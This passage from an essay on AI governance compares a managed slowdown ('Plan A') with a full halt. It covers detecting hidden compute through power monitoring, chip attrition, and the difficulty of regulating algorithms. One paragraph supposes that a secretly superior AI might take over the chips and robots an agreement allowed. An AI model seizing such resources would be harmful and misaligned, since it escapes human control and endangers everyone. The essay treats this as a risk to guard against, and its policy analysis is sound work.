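The safer plan depends on what the parties fear. A government afraid of falling behind its rival should prefer the managed slowdown, in which a project of 100,000 chips never gets ahead. A government afraid of uncontrolled superintelligence gets more time from the halt, because a hidden project has to make every discovery itself. The halt could also begin sooner, when superintelligence is further away. If it were three years of frontier progress away instead of one, the project with a million chips would need 30 years to reach it.

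A Plan A author describes how a small project might defeat a halt. In this scenario, by 2040 people have learned to live without advanced chips, and talks on restarting AI are making no progress. A hidden project with 100,000 chips has made its algorithms ten or a hundred times as efficient and is a few years from automating AI research. In two years those chips could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly 2,500 times the cap everyone else is obeying.

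Inspectors enforcing a halt therefore have to find smaller projects, including private ones. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, studied how American inspectors could do so. Sixteen H100s, the most that MIRI's agreement would leave unregistered, draw about 26 kW with cooling, day and night, which is as much as 20 households. Few commercial buildings have such a steady load, so a cluster with its own electricity meter stands out, but inspectors would have to visit sites to find one that shares a meter with a factory or large office. In many of Parshall's scenarios they would need around 30,000 visits a year, about as many as American workplace safety inspectors make.

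Parshall also calculates that a single site performing 10²⁷ FLOP in two years would need 32 MW and about 20,000 H100s running constantly. At the effective speed used in step one, it would need nearly 40,000. Only about fifty American industrial sites draw enough power to hide a project of 20,000 H100s, and all of them belong to heavily documented industries such as oil refining and steelmaking. This should help a government police its own companies, but it helps much less against a national project, because the government running the project would also control the electricity records, and Parshall leaves out off-grid power.

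### Doubts about both plans

In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader made a strong case for going further than a halt and destroying many of the existing chips, the factories and the machines that equip them. He estimated that if the agreement then collapsed, governments would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train advanced models, which would leave time to negotiate again. He also thought hidden chips would mostly fail after about five years of use, with no new ones to replace them. If so, most of the chips in a million-chip project would fail at about the time the project gained its six-month lead, though a careful operator could keep spares.

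The same reader doubted that a cheater could do much with a lead in a world without large data centres or many robots, because it would have to build them where others could see. Under Plan A, a secretly superior AI might take over some of the vast stock of chips and robots the agreement had allowed. This weakens the case for a managed slowdown more than the timing test suggests, because the test measures only the project's lead. A Plan A author accepted that dismantling the industry might be at least as good as Plan A, but was unsure how well a covert project would do.

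Plan A also depends on regulators recognizing which algorithms to restrict. In the reader's hypothetical example, an Indian company publishes an incomplete account of a training method that makes its model subtly more capable. American officials, busy with complaints about bias and environmental harm, take months to react, and by then other companies have copied the method. He doubted that such regulation could slow progress by more than half. If he is right, the declared developers would advance at 50% of frontier speed instead of 10%. No hidden project in the tables would overtake them, but they would reach superintelligence themselves in two years.

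Publication alone would not solve this. Plan A predicted that companies would invest less in algorithms that competitors could copy at once, but a co-author has since conceded that most of the reduction has to come from regulation. Another critic wanted the opposite policy, with American and Chinese officials working in each other's laboratories and serious criminal penalties for spreading new methods. That would reduce leaks to outsiders, but a hidden national project would still benefit, because its government's inspectors would see the methods. Both governments could then run a very efficient algorithm in secret.

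Restrictions on research are a weak point of the halt too. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogues 28 ways to check them, some aimed at covert projects and others at declared laboratories or the use of declared chips. It ranks them by informally weighing benefits against drawbacks such as lost privacy. The ranking suggests where to start, but it doesn't estimate how quickly inspectors would find a violation. Parshall assumes that under a halt, algorithmic efficiency would grow by 50% a year instead of tripling. Even at that slower rate, after ten years one chip would do the work of 58 at the start.

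Critics of the halt also worry about what happens if it ends. The AI Futures Project's sketch of a long shutdown let the chip industry keep growing, and a reader objected that if the shutdown broke down, a much faster race would follow. By Parshall's figures, computing power per dollar now improves by about 37% a year, and he assumes 6% under a MIRI-style agreement. After 20 years, a dollar would buy about 540 times as much computing power at 37% and about three times as much at 6%.
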